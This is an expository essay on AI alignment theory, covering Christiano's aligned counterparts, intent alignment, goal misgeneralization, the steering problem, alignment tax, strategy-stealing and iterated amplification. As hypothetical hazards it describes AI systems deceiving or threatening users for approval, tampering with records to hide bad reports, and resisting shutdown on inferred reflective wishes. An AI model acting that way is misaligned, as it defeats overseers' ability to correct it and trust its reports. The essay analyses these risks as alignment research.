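# Defining an aligned counterpart of a given learning algorithm

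## What an aligned counterpart is

An aligned counterpart of a learning algorithm is a version that is about as capable and efficient as the original but tries to do what its operators intend. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that deals with AI systems pursuing goals nobody wanted them to have. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, introduced the idea and calls it the "aligned analog".

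Christiano drew the idea as a diagram in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017. Someone builds a "benchmark AI" from certain ingredients, and the researcher must build an analog from the same ingredients, by a step that Christiano marked only with question marks. He wanted the analog to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and to remain so as the ingredients improve. A month later, in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he listed things that keep improving in machine learning: data, computers, model classes (the families of programs that training can choose from), optimization algorithms and exploration strategies. That list is a good inventory of the ingredients.

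Christiano notes next to the goals that this is a "different problem for each possible AI". The task "make advanced AI safe" has no defined endpoint, because nobody knows in advance what advanced AI will be. Once someone picks a particular algorithm, the task is to build an aligned system that uses the same materials as the algorithm and achieves nearly as much. A researcher can then say which algorithms they have succeeded with and which they have not.

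The slides contain one example, for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns what to do from scores alone, without first learning how the world works. Christiano sketched it in a few lines of code that import the learning algorithm from a module called "capabilities" and define a function, "hopefully_aligned_agent", that takes a human expert as its input. If someone invents a better learning algorithm, only the import has to change. The counterpart needs an expert that the original algorithm doesn't, though, and the expert's time counts as overhead. Christiano noted that anything beyond model-free reinforcement learning would take more work.

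### Terms from machine learning

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses data to set a program's internal numbers, called its parameters. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a search through possible parameters for ones that do well on some objective. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict delivery times with the formula minutes = w × kilometers, and its records show that a 2 km trip took 10 minutes and a 4 km trip took 20. Any procedure that turns those records into a value for w is a learning algorithm.

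Local search does this in small steps. With w = 3, the formula predicts 6 and 12 minutes, and the squared errors add up to 80. The sum falls to 45 at w = 3.5, 20 at 4, 5 at 4.5 and zero at 5. A further step to 5.5 raises it to 5, so the search stops at w = 5. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, does much the same with a vast number of parameters at once, using calculus to choose the direction of each step. The procedure selects parameter settings by their score alone, without checking why they score well.

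A policy is the learned function from what a system observes to what it does. For a program that walks through mazes, the policy takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a move, such as "left". A reward is a number that scores the program's behavior, for instance 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on agents that learn the wrong goal, writes the reward as a function R: S × A → ℝ, which assigns a number to each pair of a state in the set S and an action in the set A. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected reward over a set of training environments.

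### Intent alignment

"Aligned" is used here in the narrow sense of Christiano (2018), *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, where an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later named this property intent alignment. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples, believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because they are trying to get H whatever H wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, in which "what H wants" is part of the aim itself. On the *de re* reading, the assistant is trying to do something H does not want, and so is not aligned.

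Alignment is therefore separate from both competence and good values. An assistant who learns more about H becomes a better assistant but no more aligned. Christiano allows that an aligned AI might accidentally build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. The definition covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing for H, not deciding what the right thing is, so an AI that loyally helps a cruel operator satisfies it.

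Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". What a system is trying to do can differ from the objective that trained it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few people spend their lives maximizing that. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic, and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The apples example also extends to a harder case, in which an AI infers H's wishes from H's behavior but starts from false assumptions about how people behave and gets those wishes entirely wrong. Nobody has said how wrong an AI can be about what H wants before it counts as trying to do something else.

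In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano offered one way to define "trying". In his example, a computer is about to output a single bit, 0 or 1, and a person has no idea which value would make human extinction more likely. From that person's point of view, the bit is optimized for extinction if learning that it is a 1 makes them think a 1 is more likely to lead to extinction. "Trying" is then a correlation between what the system will do and which actions do harm, both of which the designer is unsure of. Christiano accepts that two people with different knowledge can therefore disagree about what a system is optimizing for, with no further fact to settle it. This is a real drawback in a definition that somebody is supposed to check. He also relaxed the requirement slightly, saying he would be happy with a system that had no intentions at all, so long as it was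 not trying to do anything bad.

### How training produces an unaligned system

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, sorted accident risks by origin and traced some of them, including harmful side effects, to a wrong objective function. Christiano gives his own example in *Scalable AI control*, an essay on the site Arbital with the same title as the slides. A user rewards the learner by pressing a button whenever it has done a task well. This works with a weak learner. But if the learner becomes a better party planner than the user, the plans that earn a press are the ones that look good to the user, which may not be the ones that make a good party. A stronger learner could earn presses by deceiving or threatening the user. The objective stays the same throughout, but the learner gets better at pursuing it. The button is not scalable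 in Christiano's sense, because it does not keep working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

Training on a good objective can also produce an unintended goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine the maze program trained only on mazes whose doors are red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. On all of those mazes, "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program may head for the door, or it may skillfully navigate to the red objects. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call the second outcome goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and stress that it can happen even when the designers' specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes it to features of the environment that correlate with reward during training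 but not elsewhere. In the notation of *CoinRun*, the agent earns little of the true reward R in the new environments but acts capably, as if pursuing some other reward R′.

A program that bumps into walls in the new maze has a different fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization and gives a good reason to distinguish the two faults. A policy might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that scores those results. If the scoring part is biased, better predictions can make the policy's behavior worse, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

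Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the programmers' intention and the training objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the goal the learned system pursues the inner alignment problem. They use "inner alignment" only for systems that search internally for high-scoring options, whereas "goal misgeneralization" describes a system's behavior, regardless of its internal workings.

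Outer and inner alignment are less distinct than their names suggest. In the interview with Filan, Christiano describes an AI that runs warehouse logistics and raises its score by tampering with the delivery records. The developers catch the tampering and add a report that it was bad to the training data. Two policies now fit the data. One does the logistics honestly, and the other tampers so thoroughly that no bad report reaches the data center. If the AI learns the second, one could blame the objective, which depends on reports, or the way the AI generalized from it. Christiano treats "outer" and "inner" as two steps in one kind of plan, and doubts that anyone can in general divide a system's parts between them.

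He prefers to divide the work by how much is at stake in a single decision. If the reward function is good and no single decision can do great harm, the developers can keep retraining the system and correct its errors as they appear. The harder problem that remains is a system that behaves well on average but does something catastrophic once in a quadrillion decisions.

### Why match a benchmark

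Avoiding unsafe AI is easy if nothing else matters, since people could "build a spreadsheet instead", as Christiano suggests in *Desiderata for AI alignment*. The difficulty is how much they would give up. If safe systems are weaker, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could forbid taking such risks, but a country that held back its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. Christiano thinks society will have to sacrifice something for alignment, and that agreement will be harder to reach the larger the sacrifice is. He says in the slides that without an aligned analog, there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence.

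A safe technique can still become less competitive as learning improves. Christiano's example in the Arbital essay is a car that learns to drive by copying a human. People take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, so the copy has the same delay, however good the learning becomes. A system that learns from the goals of driving (no crashes, a smooth ride, a quick arrival) can do better, and buyers have more reason to choose it as learning improves.

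A strict standard also helps keep research honest. Christiano argues that it is fairly easy to tell whether a proposal could plausibly compete but very hard to tell how far behind an uncompetitive one will fall, so a lenient standard leaves room for wishful guesses.

Joe Carlsmith uses a different standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* He does not require safe AI to keep up with extremely incautious actors, and he allows for giving up some benefits for the sake of safety. This is a sensible account of a good outcome, but it is less useful for posing a problem about a given algorithm because it does not specify how much capability one may give up.

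But the stricter standard may be impossible to meet. Christiano admits this and replies that understanding a fundamental obstruction would help society prepare for AI it cannot fully align. That reply depends on somebody finding the obstruction, and researchers might spend years without meeting the standard or learning why they cannot. Christiano also did not offer the standard as a forecast. In the Arbital essay, he guessed that doing nothing special would be enough for the AI progress that actually occurs, and said he studied worse trajectories to find work that would make them harmless.

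### A provisional definition

Comparing an aligned system with an unaligned one takes a common yardstick, since the two may pursue quite different ends. Christiano's answer is to compare them on subgoals that nearly any end requires, such as earning an income or staying physically secure. With that in place, let A be a benchmark algorithm that produces a system from certain ingredients. An algorithm B is an aligned counterpart of A if:

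1. B works from the same ingredients as A, and keeps working, without new insights, as they improve.
2. The system B produces performs nearly as well as the one A produces, at nearly the same total cost, human labor included.
3. The system B produces is intent-aligned: it is trying to do what its operators want.

Without the first clause, B could qualify by using a bigger computer. Without the second, a harmless program that achieves almost nothing would qualify, and without the third, A would be its own counterpart. The first clause is easy to check, because anyone can list an algorithm's ingredients. "Nearly" needs a measure, and Christiano proposed that the share of resources spent on alignment should shrink towards zero as systems grow more powerful. The third clause needs a test for what a system is trying to do, and people who know different things get different answers from the interview's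 test.

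## The steering problem and the meaning of "equally competitive"

Christiano asked what it means to match a capable system some years before he drew his diagram of the aligned analog. In 2014 he posed the steering problem, in which the thing to match is a person. He supposes that AI research has reproduced human-level cognitive abilities and that programmers can use them as black boxes, giving them inputs and getting outputs without needing to know how they work. *The Steering Problem*, the abridged text he republished in 2018, defines the problem as using these black boxes to write a program that is "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities".

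He thought this part could go badly even if the rest of AI research went well. People can say what it means to predict well, or to act well toward a given goal, but not what it means to be as useful as possible. With human-level black boxes, somebody could probably build an autonomous corporation that maximizes its own growth. If the boxes were cheaper than human employees, such corporations could displace ordinary ones, and they might then pay people to protect them or campaign for policy changes. Machines would do very well at goals people can define, such as building bigger factories, and much less well at the rest.

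### What the black boxes can do

Christiano calls the human Hugh and gives each black box a contract, a condition that it must meet to count as "Hugh-level".

A question-answerer takes a statement and returns a probability. The statement may be in ordinary language (a third party will win the US presidency in 2016) or about code (a certain program will output 1). The question-answerer is Hugh-level if it "never makes judgments predictably worse than Hugh's". It may get a question wrong that Hugh would have got right, as long as nobody could have predicted that Hugh would do better on that question.

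An online learner sees labeled examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and guesses the label of the next x. The examples might be photographs of mushrooms with the labels "edible" and "poisonous". The learner is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of examples, its next guess is on average at least as good as the one Hugh would make from the same examples.

A reinforcement learner acts in an environment, receives rewards, and tries to maximize their discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received two rounds from now is worth 8.1. The learner is Hugh-level if, whatever it has observed so far, its expected discounted reward from then on is as good as Hugh's would be. The expectation is over the physical situations that the people posing the problem think such an agent might be in, so this definition depends partly on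 their beliefs.

Hugh always has a reasonably powerful computer, so he can turn raw camera data into a picture before he judges it. Christiano looked for abilities that people can measure unambiguously and that would suffice as building blocks for human-level performance on a very wide range of other tasks. None of the contracts mentions motives, so a question-answerer that meets its contract is equally useful for planning a robbery or a wedding.

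These boxes reproduce whole human performances. In the full 2014 text of *The steering problem* on Arbital, Christiano also considers abilities closer to the functions of the brain, such as a box that learns as well as a person who spends only 500 milliseconds on each example. He expected that version to be harder because it would be very difficult to work out a person's goals by looking at their brain, and a system made of similar low-level parts might behave just as unpredictably.

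### Why unlimited computation is not enough

The most extreme box Christiano considers can run any algorithm in a single time step. It is in some sense Hugh-level at every task that someone can state precisely, but Christiano did not see how to use it to solve the steering problem.

His example is an AI that runs an academic conference. The organizers could write down exactly what makes a conference good and have the box search for the best plan. The search would take one step, but the organizers would still have to describe all their complex and varied requirements. They could instead have the box imitate successful organizers, but it would never outperform them. Or they could have it maximize the attendees' satisfaction. Evaluating satisfaction thoroughly would add greatly to the cost of the conference, and evaluating it superficially would lead to a conference "optimized for superficial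 metrics". Extra computing power probably makes this last problem worse, since a stronger search finds more plans that do well on a survey but are otherwise bad.

One reply is that a powerful enough computer could work out what the organizers want by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for the reward function behind a record of someone's behavior. To isolate the difficulty, Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", in which the researcher has unlimited computation and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem "wide open".

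People make mistakes. Suppose an organizer books a hall with 200 seats and 300 people come. She may have wanted a small audience, or she may have wanted everyone to have a seat and misjudged how many would come. The lookup table contains the booking and everything she would say about it afterwards, but nothing in it is marked as a mistake. A perfectly accurate model of her would make the same booking. To do better than she does, an AI needs a theory of which parts of her behavior to disregard, and more data about her behavior does not supply one. Christiano doubted that writing down how people depart from rationality would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior.

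Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is not enough to identify what they want, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows. For example, a perfectly rational conference organizer who wants a full hall does exactly the same things as a perfectly perverse one who wants an empty hall and always chooses the action that serves this wish worst. The two explanations are about equally short, but satisfying the organizer's preferences would mean filling the hall under the first and keeping it empty under the second.

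Christiano had a way around the problem but did not find it fully satisfying. *The state of the steering problem*, also on Arbital, contrasts two ways of deciding what counts as a mistake. A black-box method counts a judgment as a mistake if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. A white-box method looks for where the process that produced the judgment went wrong. All his candidate solutions used the black-box method, so an AI might "know" that someone is making a mistake and still not care. He could not see how to make a white-box solution work, even with a perfect model of the person and unlimited time to think.

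Unlimited computation also doesn't remove the need for communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a process in which rational agents come to agree about a set of tasks. The agents can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But if the number of possible states in a task grows exponentially with the length of its description, so does the amount of communication they need, even with unlimited computing power. A task with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. This result concerns high-confidence agreement across a whole task, and the organizers of a conference can probably manage with less. It is still a good reason not to assume that faster computers will eventually solve the problem.

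### Usefulness by conversion

Christiano defines "as useful" by what happens when a program replaces Hugh. Let H be a box that simulates Hugh, or consults a Hugh who is working remotely, and that takes as long to answer as the Hugh-level boxes do. A project with some aim X may use as many copies of H as its resources allow. A program P is as useful as Hugh for X if there is an efficient way to turn every project that accomplishes X with H into one that does so with P. The new project must not take much more time, computation, human labor or other resources, or have significant additional side effects. P is as useful as Hugh in general if this holds for the tasks that people care about most.

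Suppose two professors use 40 copies of Hugh to organize a conference. They spend 10 hours explaining what they want, and the copies then make 2,000 decisions, from the choice of hall to the seating at dinner. The professors look for a program to replace Hugh.

One program proposes each decision and waits for a professor to approve it. At three minutes per decision, the approvals take 100 hours, so the professors' own work rises from 10 hours to 110. That extra labor makes the program a failure even if the conference is excellent. Another program maximizes the score on an exit survey and costs no more than Hugh did, but if it gets its score by serving free wine just before the survey, it has not accomplished X. A third finds a cheap hall by reserving every hotel in town and canceling all but one at the last minute, a side effect that a well-motivated Hugh would have avoided. A program passes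 on this project if the professors can give it about the same 10 hours of instructions and get as good a conference for about the same money.

The new project may look quite different from the old one. A single program could replace all 40 copies, and it need not make any decision the way Hugh would. This is an advantage over a definition that requires imitation. But the definition covers every project, and nobody can try them all, so no number of successful conferences can prove that P is as useful as Hugh. A single project that cannot be converted would refute the claim.

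Including human labor rules out the most obvious solution, in which people keep making the decisions and use AI as a tool. Christiano accepts that solution for limited systems, but he illustrates the problem at scale by imagining a million people overseeing a million human-level machines each, or engineers overseeing the handling of individual Google searches. More overseers would not help if they could not follow the work, like a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists.

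"Well-motivated" has two possible readings. On the one Christiano calls easiest, the requirement holds for any human Hugh, so a program made from boxes at Hugh's level should be as useful as Hugh. The standard is then lower if Hugh is lazy than if he is equally able but devoted. The other reading uses the ordinary sense of the word, "motivated to help the user's project succeed". On both readings, the condition applies to Hugh and the program only has to get results, so a program with alarming motives could pass if every conversion worked. Intent alignment, by contrast, is a condition on what the program itself is trying to do.

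The benchmarks also differ, because Hugh is on the user's side, whereas the benchmark algorithm in the provisional definition may be unaligned. Christiano himself switches to a benchmark that may be unaligned when he considers abilities far beyond the human level, where there is no Hugh to compare with. He then asks for what amount to aligned counterparts, systems that work towards their owner's interests and are nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems anyone could build from the available abilities.

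### Convenient black boxes

In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano reviewed his candidate solutions for each kind of box. He thought he had a reasonable solution for a question-answerer, although it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For a predictor, he had a promising solution that engineers could test thoroughly, but it required the predictor to be very powerful. For a reinforcement learner, his solution was "superficially plausible", and he had little idea whether it would work. This case mattered most because he believed that solving it would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions. Even so, he found the problem much easier than he had expected.

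In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano's main criticisms of the steering problem are that it lacks precision and that it relies on well-defined black boxes that may not match the abilities researchers actually develop. The conference example shows the lack of precision. If the professors had needed 12 hours instead of 10, the definition would not determine whether that was "much more expensive".

The complaint about black boxes is more serious. The contract for an online learner holds after any sequence of examples, and no real learning system comes with such a guarantee. Real systems also have training data and internal structure that a designer could use, and a black box hides both. Christiano had already considered in 2014 that real abilities might be richer than his boxes, which would make them easier to use well, or messier, which would make them harder. He answered that useful general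 techniques might carry over in either case.

By 2017 he preferred to start from existing learning methods, which are fully specified, and ask whether an alignment technique would keep working as those methods improve. Answering that still involves guesses about future AI, but people who know how reinforcement learning works today have more basis for arguing about what a better version would do than for arguing about Hugh.

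### The gap between our values and others

Without Hugh as the benchmark, we need another standard for usefulness. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano compares two uses of the same technology. He wants AI to be as good at serving human values as it is at serving any others, or as close to that as possible, and he calls the shortfall a gap.

The party planner from that essay, which works for its user's approval, shows how a gap can open. If the same learner depended on parties for its income, it would apply all its skill to the most profitable party. As learning improves, profits keep rising. The user's enjoyment levels off at about the point where the user can no longer tell a better plan from a worse one, so the gap grows even though the approval-trained planner gets no worse.

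Christiano measures the gap on the subgoals that nearly any goal requires. Suppose one AI works for a medical charity and another tries to maximize a bank balance. Nobody can compare patients with dollars, but both systems need income. If they start with the same computers and capital, and the charity's AI earns $80 million while the other earns $100 million, the charity's AI is 20% behind on that subgoal.

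The charity may also be at a disadvantage because curing people is harder than filling an account, and the method ignores this. Christiano admits that human values might be fundamentally harder to realize than simpler ones. But he argues that closing the gap on shared subgoals would still be "pretty good news", because he thinks catastrophes come mostly from AI systems that fail to pursue those subgoals on people's behalf. That is a strong claim about what determines the long-run future, and he examined it at length in 2019.

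### How much extra cost

The gap is the difference between what two systems achieve, so a definition also needs a limit on the resources the aligned one may use. Christiano proposed such a limit in *Desiderata for AI alignment* (February 2017), which asks for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable.

Christiano calls a method "secure" if it works even in the least convenient world, where nature behaves like an adversary. He hopes that an AI will never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they physically control its hardware and training, though he does not expect it to perform well on every input. Tests alone cannot establish that a method is secure, so a researcher also needs an argument. He adds that real attackers exist, and that rapid AI progress may leave little time to learn from failures.

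Christiano thinks that "scalable", in the sense already given, probably excludes any method that depends on hand-written reward functions. A scalable technique may still need some work to carry over to future systems. In *Scalable AI control* he says that a 1% increase in the difficulty of deploying AI would be fine, as would a constant amount of work for each new problem. A technique is not scalable if it relies on insights that nobody has had yet, or on work that is large compared with all AI research.

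A competitive method needs little extra data or computation and no extra engineering for each new domain, and it lets developers use whatever techniques they like. More precisely, its overhead h(C) is sublinear in the benchmark's cost C, meaning that h(C)/C tends to zero as C grows. Christiano counts both spending on alignment research and the extra cost of running the system as overhead.

An overhead equal to the square root of the cost meets this condition, and a constant doubling does not:

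| Overhead | Share of a cost of 10,000 units | Share of a cost of 100 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 units | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Square root of the cost | 1% (100 units) | 0.01% (10,000 units) |
| Equal to the cost | 100% | 100% |

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano aims for a "modest additive overhead" that does not depend on the difficulty of the problem or the capability of the AI, as in the first row. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (Christiano, 2019) says that the proportional overhead should ideally converge to zero for more complex models, and that at worst it should be a constant factor. In the comments he adds that it may be productive to relax the requirement further, to at most a polynomial slowdown, so by June 2019 he was willing to accept the last row. If the counterpart's compute is the square of the benchmark's, it uses 10,000 times as much when the benchmark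 uses 10,000 units, and 100 million times as much when the benchmark uses 100 million. No buyer would accept that overhead, but he offered the relaxation as a way to make progress on the research problem.

The sublinear condition has a weakness of its own, because it constrains overhead only in the limit. An overhead of 1,000 times the square root of the resources the benchmark uses is sublinear. When the benchmark uses 10,000 units, this overhead is 100,000 units, or ten times what the benchmark uses. It is smaller than the overhead of a constant doubling only when the benchmark uses more than a million units. If the systems that matter use less than that, the method with sublinear overhead is the worse choice. A usable definition therefore has to specify the scale of the comparison as well as the rate of growth.

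Christiano suspects that people can coordinate well enough for aligned AI to be 10% more expensive, or "maybe even twice as expensive", without disaster. He still aims for no added expense because he thinks that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies will turn out to be completely impractical.

Many people now call the overhead an *alignment tax*. LessWrong's entry on the term describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment eliminates all performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The truth presumably lies in between, and Christiano tries in his proposals to determine how far from the first extreme one can go.

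### Training and performance

A single figure for overhead does not show whether the extra resources go to training or to use. Suppose a benchmark system needs 100 units of resources for training and 1 unit for each of 1,000 tasks, or 1,100 in total. A counterpart that needs twice as much for training uses 1,200 units, which is 9% more, while one that needs twice as much per task uses 2,100, which is 91% more. Christiano's hopes for a small overhead depend on this difference. In the scheme he discusses on Arbital, people and AI assistants may take hours to evaluate a decision that the system made in a minute, but only to produce training data, so the trained system acts without waiting for them.

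*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness in a similar way. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

Hubinger applies both tests to a proposal to train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect it for deception. Training could take a lot of compute, because the agent has to gather data by acting and learns little from each attempt. The environment's safety features might also make it harder to simulate. Language modeling takes less compute, but he points out that this doesn't matter if only reinforcement learning can produce anything powerful. Performance depends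 on whether anyone can design an environment that rewards all the behavior people want, from good decisions to fine motor control.

Another of Hubinger's proposals is imitative amplification, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. He expects this training to be efficient for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for motor control. With perfect training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people who consult one another. If some hard problems require insights that no such tree can reproduce, the model will fail to solve them, however efficient its training is.

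Hubinger's distinction is useful because a remedy for one kind of failure may not fix the other. More computing power could make a proposal practical if its training requires too much computation, but it would not give the tree of people an insight they cannot reach.

His tests are less suited to defining a counterpart of a particular algorithm. Under them, a procedure that causes a six-month delay is competitive for a team that is a year ahead but not for one that is a month ahead. An aligned system could also fill every economic niche that Hubinger has in mind and still lose customers to an unaligned system that does the same jobs better. The second clause of the provisional definition avoids both problems by comparing the counterpart's performance and cost with the benchmark's.

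### Strategy-stealing

A counterpart might fall behind its benchmark at some tasks without losing anything that matters in the long run. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers whether it is enough for the counterpart to match the benchmark at gaining influence.

The name comes from game theory. If the second player had a winning strategy in a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

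Christiano assumes that something similar holds for the long-run future. Whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use. If an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, the people who control the rest can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, symmetry suggests that the AI and each group will end up with equal shares, so people will keep about 99% of the influence.

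The assumption would justify measuring competitiveness on shared subgoals. An aligned AI would have to be as good as an unaligned one at earning money and protecting what it earns, but it would not have to be as good at curing disease as the unaligned one is at, say, covering a planet with solar panels. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Christiano accordingly asks for an AI that acquires influence as effectively as the benchmark and stays responsive to people's instructions. The AI should use its influence to give people security and the resources to "reflect and grow wiser".

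However, an unaligned AI may pursue one particular goal, with a plan that serves only that goal, rather than influence as such. The assumption therefore includes the claim that good plans for a particular long-term result can be translated into good plans for gaining flexible influence.

Christiano lists ways in which it could fail. The most obvious is that alignment may be hard, so that people can build effective AI only for goals that are easy to check. Institutions may have the same limitation, and groups may find it easier to coordinate around simple goals than complicated ones.

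People also have bodies and minds that an opponent can attack. They may need to stay alive and sane to work out what they want, whereas an AI with a fixed goal doesn't have to work that out. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others, which matters as long as human opinion has influence.

The symmetry argument also requires a zero-sum game, which Jessica Taylor assumed in an earlier version of it. Threats break that condition because an AI that does not care about cities can threaten to destroy them, while people who make the same threat risk losing something they want to keep.

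Finally, people care about things other than the distant future. Suppose that in the example above, they devote only a tenth of their resources to long-run influence while the AI devotes all of its resources to it. Then only 9.9 of their 99 units go toward influence, and the AI's share of the total rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, objected in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the value of the future.

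Christiano wants an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts and even assists correction by people. Dai's main objection is that an AI that respects its operators' short-term wishes will also respect their errors, which an unaligned rival will exploit. For example, the operators may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the wishes he has in mind are closer to a request to make money and then ensure that the operator stays in control of it, rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The AI can then use everything it knows to choose the means.

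The reply makes the assumption more plausible but alignment harder to check. Christiano explained that he means the preferences people would have on reflection, since users may be unable to tell whether they are still in control. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist someone trying to switch it off if it believed that person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano answered that "shut down" and "remain in control" must also be interpreted as people would interpret them on reflection. An overseer who saw an AI resist being switched off therefore could not easily tell whether it was aligned or dangerous.

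In a talk on whether good values can compete, Carlsmith worries that even if technical alignment were solved, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering may lose to "locust-like" value systems that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and abilities. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends part of its income on what its operators value and grows by 2%. After a century, the first has about 73% of their combined resources. Unlike Christiano's one-time advantage, this one keeps growing. The slower AI's operators could remove it only by giving up some of what they wanted the AI for.

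## Model-free reinforcement learning with an amplified overseer

Suppose a city uses model-free reinforcement learning, which works from scores alone, to train an agent that writes bus timetables. In each episode the agent proposes a timetable, a simulator runs it, and the agent gets a score. A benchmark agent could be trained on any score a computer can calculate, such as fare revenue, and after enough episodes it might well find timetables that earn more than any timetable a person could write.

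Besides revenue, the city wants nurses to reach the hospital before the early shift, drivers to get breaks, and a village with eight passengers a day to have a bus. Nobody can write all of this into a formula, but an experienced planner can score a timetable. Her scores are a good reward only while she can tell better timetables from worse ones, and the same is true of the approval that trains Christiano's party planner. The aligned counterpart therefore needs a reward that stays trustworthy when the agent becomes better at the task than its judge. In his slides, Christiano called producing this reward function the "key challenge".

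The aligned counterpart may use the same learning algorithm, simulator and computers as the benchmark, plus some of the planner's time. In 2017, Christiano said he would be happy with an overhead of 20%. The counterpart must be aligned (his word at the time was "benign") on every input, as he requires of a secure method. Success would mean an agent that performs as well as the best one the learning algorithm can produce, along with good evidence that no input would make it behave in a misaligned way.

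### Training each agent with a stronger overseer

Christiano proposed a construction called ALBA in 2016 and described the general strategy behind it in March 2017. The overseer works only during training, so she can be slow and get help.

1. The planner trains a weak agent, A₀, by showing it what to do or by scoring its attempts. A₀ makes no better decisions than she does, but it is much faster.
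2. She works with many copies of A₀. Christiano suggested giving the person an hour and thousands of consultations. This group is slow, but it should make better decisions than she or A₀ would alone.
3. The group scores the attempts of a new agent, A₁, and reinforcement learning trains A₁ to earn high scores.
4. The planner works with copies of A₁, this stronger group trains A₂, and so on.

Step 2 is amplification and step 3 is distillation. Suppose A₀ can answer small questions in a second, such as whether six drivers can cover route 14 with legal breaks. The planner might check 20 such things in an hour on her own, but with A₀ she can check 2,000 and then score the whole timetable. A₁ learns to write timetables that score well under these checks, taking a few seconds for each. When the planner later judges a plan for the whole region, she can ask copies of A₁ about each town's timetable.

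Distillation turns an hour of group work into one quick decision, and may lose some of the group's ability. Christiano expected a trained agent to manage roughly the tasks that the overseer can do and the learning algorithm can learn. If the group notices bad connections in a timetable but the algorithm cannot learn to avoid them, A₁ will keep making them. Training also will not reward a clever timetable if the group cannot see its merits, even if the algorithm could find it.

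Training a long sequence of agents could be expensive, so Christiano also described a version with a single agent, which trains continually while copies of it help to judge it. The new risk is that the copies mislead the planner into rewarding manipulation, so that training produces more manipulation and the next copies mislead her further. She could break this cycle by sometimes judging without the copies or by consulting an older version of the agent, but Christiano pointed out that both remedies partly bring back the sequence of agents. Some methods of learning a reward may also require the agent's abilities to grow gradually, which is harder to arrange with a single agent.

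In January 2016, Christiano had described the ideal that this process approximates. Hugh, the person in the steering problem, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best available way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

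No real computer can run HCH, so Christiano also defined versions of it for particular algorithms. For a reinforcement learning algorithm A, max-HCHᴬ is what A outputs when it maximizes the evaluation of a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. This is very close to a definition of an aligned counterpart, because A can be replaced with another algorithm. The system cannot be more capable than A. Christiano's intuition was that it could probably match A, but he did not know whether it would continue to reflect the person's judgment. A more guarded person would make the system safer but less capable.

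People disagree about how much HCH could do even in principle. One optimistic guess is that ten levels of people, each working for a day and consulting ten others, could start without calculus and work out general relativity. Together they would do more than a billion days of work, but each person has only one day, which is too short to become fluent in calculus.

### The argument by induction

Christiano argued by induction that every agent in the sequence is aligned. The planner is on the city's side to begin with. If an aligned overseer always trains an aligned agent, and an aligned agent always makes for an aligned group, then alignment passes from each round to the next. Each part of the argument needs a premise of its own:

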